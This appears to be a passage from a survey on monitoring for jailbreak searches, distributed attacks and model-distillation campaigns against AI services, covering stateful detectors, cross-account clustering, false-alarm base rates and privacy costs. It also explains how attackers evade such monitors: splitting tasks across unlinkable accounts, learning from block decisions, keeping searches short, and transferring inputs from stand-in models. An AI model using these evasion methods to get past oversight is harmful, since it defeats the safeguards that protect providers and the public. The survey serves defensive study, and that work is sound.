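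*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that succeeded against two deployed misuse classifiers. The attack needed 660,000 queries for one classifier and 800,000 for the other, sent from accounts exempt from bans. The paper recommends batch-level monitoring.

### Stateful detection for image classifiers

A stateless defence uses only the current input, while a stateful one also uses a record of earlier inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a stateful defence for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They noted that query attacks such as the Boundary Attack work in small steps and so have to send many similar images.

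Their detector keeps each account's recent queries for a limited time or up to a limited number. It stores an encoding of each picture, a list of 256 numbers, instead of the picture itself. A neural network computes the encoding, and its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a slightly shifted, rotated or brightened copy. Comparing pixels directly would work badly, because a small rotation can change a great many of them. For each new query $q$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar stored queries $q_1,\dots,q_k$ and computes the average distance to them:

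$$d(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(q)-E(q_i)\rVert$$

where $E$ is the encoding. It raises an alert if $d(q)$ falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 50. A larger $k$ makes the detector harder to avoid, but the benefit levelled off at about 50, and the detector can't raise an alert until it has $k$ earlier queries to compare.

The detector's threshold was set so that it would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if someone sent them in random order. After an alert, the provider can clear the stored queries and ban the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out what triggered the ban.

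Two standard attacks on a classifier of small images still succeeded every time, but they triggered many alerts. The Boundary Attack sent an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alerts, while the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues sent 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both averaged one alert per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alert and starts over after each one, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could.

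If every alert had led to a ban, an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. Chen and colleagues therefore measure their defence by the number of accounts needed, and assume that each has some cost, such as a phone number or a credit card. They also tested attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries. With simple disguises, the second attack still triggered at least 100 alerts on average.

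The 0.1% false-alarm rate may understate how often real customers would be flagged. The training pictures are unrelated to one another, but a customer might upload successive frames of a video or ten edits of the same photograph. The rate is also per query. If false alarms were independent, an account that sent 1,000 ordinary queries would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Loosening the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that this trade-off is inherent in such detectors and derived upper limits on their detection rates for a broad class of similarity measures.

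### Comparing conversations across accounts

Text is harder to compare than images because prompts with similar wording can have different purposes, and the same purpose can be worded in very different ways. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for language-model agents that handles this problem in stages and compares activity both within and between accounts. They designed it for attackers who split a harmful task among several accounts so that each part looks innocent.

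A language model first scores each request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1, taking the conversation so far into account. The system then embeds the request and its context and compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which group similar conversations from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.

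A second language model reviews the request if it looks suspicious by itself, or if the combined scores in its cluster exceed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for a single request and 2.5 for the sum of a cluster's five highest scores. Five conversations that score 0.6 would each pass alone, but together they total 3.0 and trigger a review. The second model reads the new request alongside the related conversations and decides whether to allow it. About 99% of traffic has negligible extra delay because the system compares each request with cluster centres, not with every stored conversation.

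Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared this system with a monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

| Benign conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
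| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both settings, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. On a real service, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. In a stream of 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% also means that the system refuses about 400 benign conversations. The detection rates are generous because an attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker gets answers to all the others.

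In a two-month red-teaming exercise, six people attacked successive versions of the monitor more than 100,000 times under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to detect, because people developing a jailbreak try variants of it across many sessions, even when they change accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

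### One million accounts and ten attackers

As with refusals to compare prompts, most of the people a detector flags are innocent if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has one million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers. A detector that catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of innocent accounts will flag about 1,010 accounts, about 1,000 of them innocent. The table shows the same service with other false-alarm rates.

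| False-alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, automatic bans would remove 100 innocent customers for every attacker. If a person instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged account, one round would take about 168 hours. A large provider could manage that once, but the detector has to keep running. If accounts were tested weekly and errors were independent, about 5% of innocent accounts, or 50,000, would be falsely flagged at least once in a year.

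False alarms are unlikely to be independent, because the same kinds of customer will set off the detector repeatedly. A developer testing 300 versions of a prompt sends similar queries at machine speed, as does a company running a benchmark. A safety researcher does the same and also collects refusals. These customers would get most of the false alarms, and some of them do testing that the provider's security depends on.

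A second check can reduce false alarms considerably. If it clears 99% of the innocent accounts the first one flagged, about ten remain. As with a second judge model, the second check has to make different mistakes from the first, and a reviewing model that sees the same 300 similar prompts may make the same ones.

### After an alert

Published accounts of enforcement are brief. Google disables the accounts and projects of people it identifies as misusing its models, and uses what it learns to strengthen its classifiers and models. An alert that comes too late to stop an attack can still be useful, because the provider can add the successful input to its training data.

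The provider can also respond without banning the account. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a defence that keeps learning during a jailbreak search. In tests, the model's replies stayed closer to refusals than to compliant answers as the search went on. A defence like this could suit services that people use without an account. A provider could also slow down a suspicious account while someone reviews it, which would disrupt an innocent customer much less than a ban.

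Any visible response gives the attacker some information. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, then combine the answers. An attacker who learned only from the monitor's decisions to allow or block succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the timing of a ban with a random delay, but a provider can't delay its refusal of a harmful request in the same way.

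### Attacks that send few queries

A detector that compares each query with the 50 most similar stored queries can't catch an attack that finishes in 20, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison attack averaged fewer than 20 queries per success on several models. Requiring fewer stored queries would catch shorter searches, but it would also flag more people who had only rephrased a question a few times.

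An attacker who develops an input on a stand-in model and then submits it to the target leaves even less to find, because the provider sees only the finished input. Chen and colleagues say their approach cannot, by definition, detect such attacks. They recommend combining it with a defence that makes the classifier more resistant to copied inputs. Adversarial training can make those inputs fail, and monitoring can catch an attacker who then has to search on the target.

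In a prompt injection attack, the query containing the planted instruction comes from the victim's account, so banning the flagged account would punish the victim. Comparing accounts may work better, because if the same hidden text reaches many people's agents, the monitor could group those conversations and trace them to a single web page or sender.

### Activity spread over many accounts

Per-account monitoring works best when one account sends many queries. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) expresses this with a simple model in which the evidence against an account grows with the square root of the number of queries it has sent:

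$$z\approx\epsilon\sqrt{v}$$

Here $v$ is the number of queries, $\epsilon$ is the strength of the evidence in each query, and $z$ is how far the account stands out from ordinary ones, in standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a threshold of about 3.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an account crosses that threshold after roughly 950 queries. An account with 100 queries has a $z$ of only 1, which many innocent accounts reach by chance. If the provider can link 100 such accounts, it can pool their 10,000 queries, and $z$ rises to 10.

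The defender's main problem is therefore finding which accounts belong together. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times. In one campaign, the accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods.

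Bans alone did not end this activity, because a new account replaced each one that Anthropic closed. Anthropic has since tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most often. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. These are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors, and it published little of the underlying evidence.

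Payment and network records won't always connect an attacker's accounts, and timing won't always distinguish the attacker from honest customers. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers* proves that if some honest customers run programs with the same timing as an attacker's, no timing test can flag the attacker more often than it flags those customers.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well a provider could detect distillation campaigns from query text alone by adding simulated campaigns to public records of real chatbot conversations. Each week, the monitor identified the group of accounts whose topics moved together most unusually and compared it with the most unusual groups from past weeks. On 17 weeks of data held out until the design was final, three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with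 false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. In earlier tests, monitors that analyzed one account at a time caught almost none.

The main limit on Khilar's monitor was that ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. The monitor can detect a campaign only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive of these groups. When Khilar simulated customers testing a model on a standard set of maths questions, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about four weeks out of five, as often as it did for distillation. He therefore advises providers to have people review alerts before acting on them.

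In Khilar's main tests, attackers held at least 14% of the accounts. When they held 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Ten attackers among a million accounts would be only 0.001%. Jailbreak searches may be easier to detect than distillation, because a search keeps returning to one question while a distiller asks many different ones, but Khilar did not test this.

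His monitor did much better as a supplement to other evidence. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it identified 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and the best threshold.

Sun and colleagues studied attacks spread across accounts that the provider cannot connect. They tested ten defences on 91 tasks, and allowed each to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits, including one that was given the exact part of a task each request would supply. Recognising individual requests more accurately could not solve the problem, because innocent users made the same requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs some other constraint, such as reliable identification or a cost for each new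 account. Both make a service harder to use for people who have no suitable documents or payment card, or who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

### Detection in time

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude from public reports that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only in hindsight. Attackers use many accounts in different places, so a provider may not connect the queries until long after it has answered them. A partial exception is the largest campaign Anthropic reported, which Anthropic says it found while the campaign was still running. That campaign came to more than 13 million exchanges in total, so the company Anthropic accuses may already have had millions of answers by then.

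Khilar gives a formula for the shortest average wait. If the provider combines evidence from week to week and accepts a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, the best possible test needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks, where $D$ measures how much a week with a campaign differs from an ordinary one. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $D$ at 0.5, the wait is about nine weeks. If the campaign is ten times less distinctive, it is nearly two years.

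Late detection does more harm in distillation than in a jailbreak search. A distiller can use every answer received before the ban. A jailbreak search may yield nothing harmful until it succeeds, so an alert near the end can still prevent the attack. But once the attacker has a working jailbreak, one more query may be enough to get a harmful answer, and closing the account can't take that answer back. Javaheri and colleagues still consider real-time monitoring worth developing, because it could protect against many kinds of attack that are hard to recognise in a single reply.

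### Stored queries and privacy

All of these methods require the provider to keep a record of users' queries. People discuss illnesses, legal trouble and confidential work with chatbots, so this record is valuable to thieves and to anyone who can demand access to it. Chen and colleagues warned of this risk even for pictures, and stored encodings instead of the pictures partly to reduce it. An encoding still reveals roughly what a query was about, because it must capture enough to find similar queries. Brown and colleagues' system also has to keep some conversations in readable form so that a language model can review them.

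A provider that monitors queries across accounts may refuse one person's request partly because of what strangers have asked. Khilar notes that pooling everyone's queries into one statistic can create a side channel, an indirect way for information to leak. For example, a user who noticed that the monitor had become stricter about a topic might infer that others had been asking about it.

Retention rules limit how far back a monitor can look. A provider that has promised to delete queries after 30 days can't compare today's queries with those from the start of a search two months ago. Some business customers may not allow any storage, and a provider that agrees to this can't use stored queries to detect a search from their accounts. A provider can avoid part of this problem by using a test that adds up weekly scores, because it can then keep the scores and delete the text. But without the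 text, a reviewer will have little evidence for deciding later whether the account's owner was an attacker or a developer testing a prompt.
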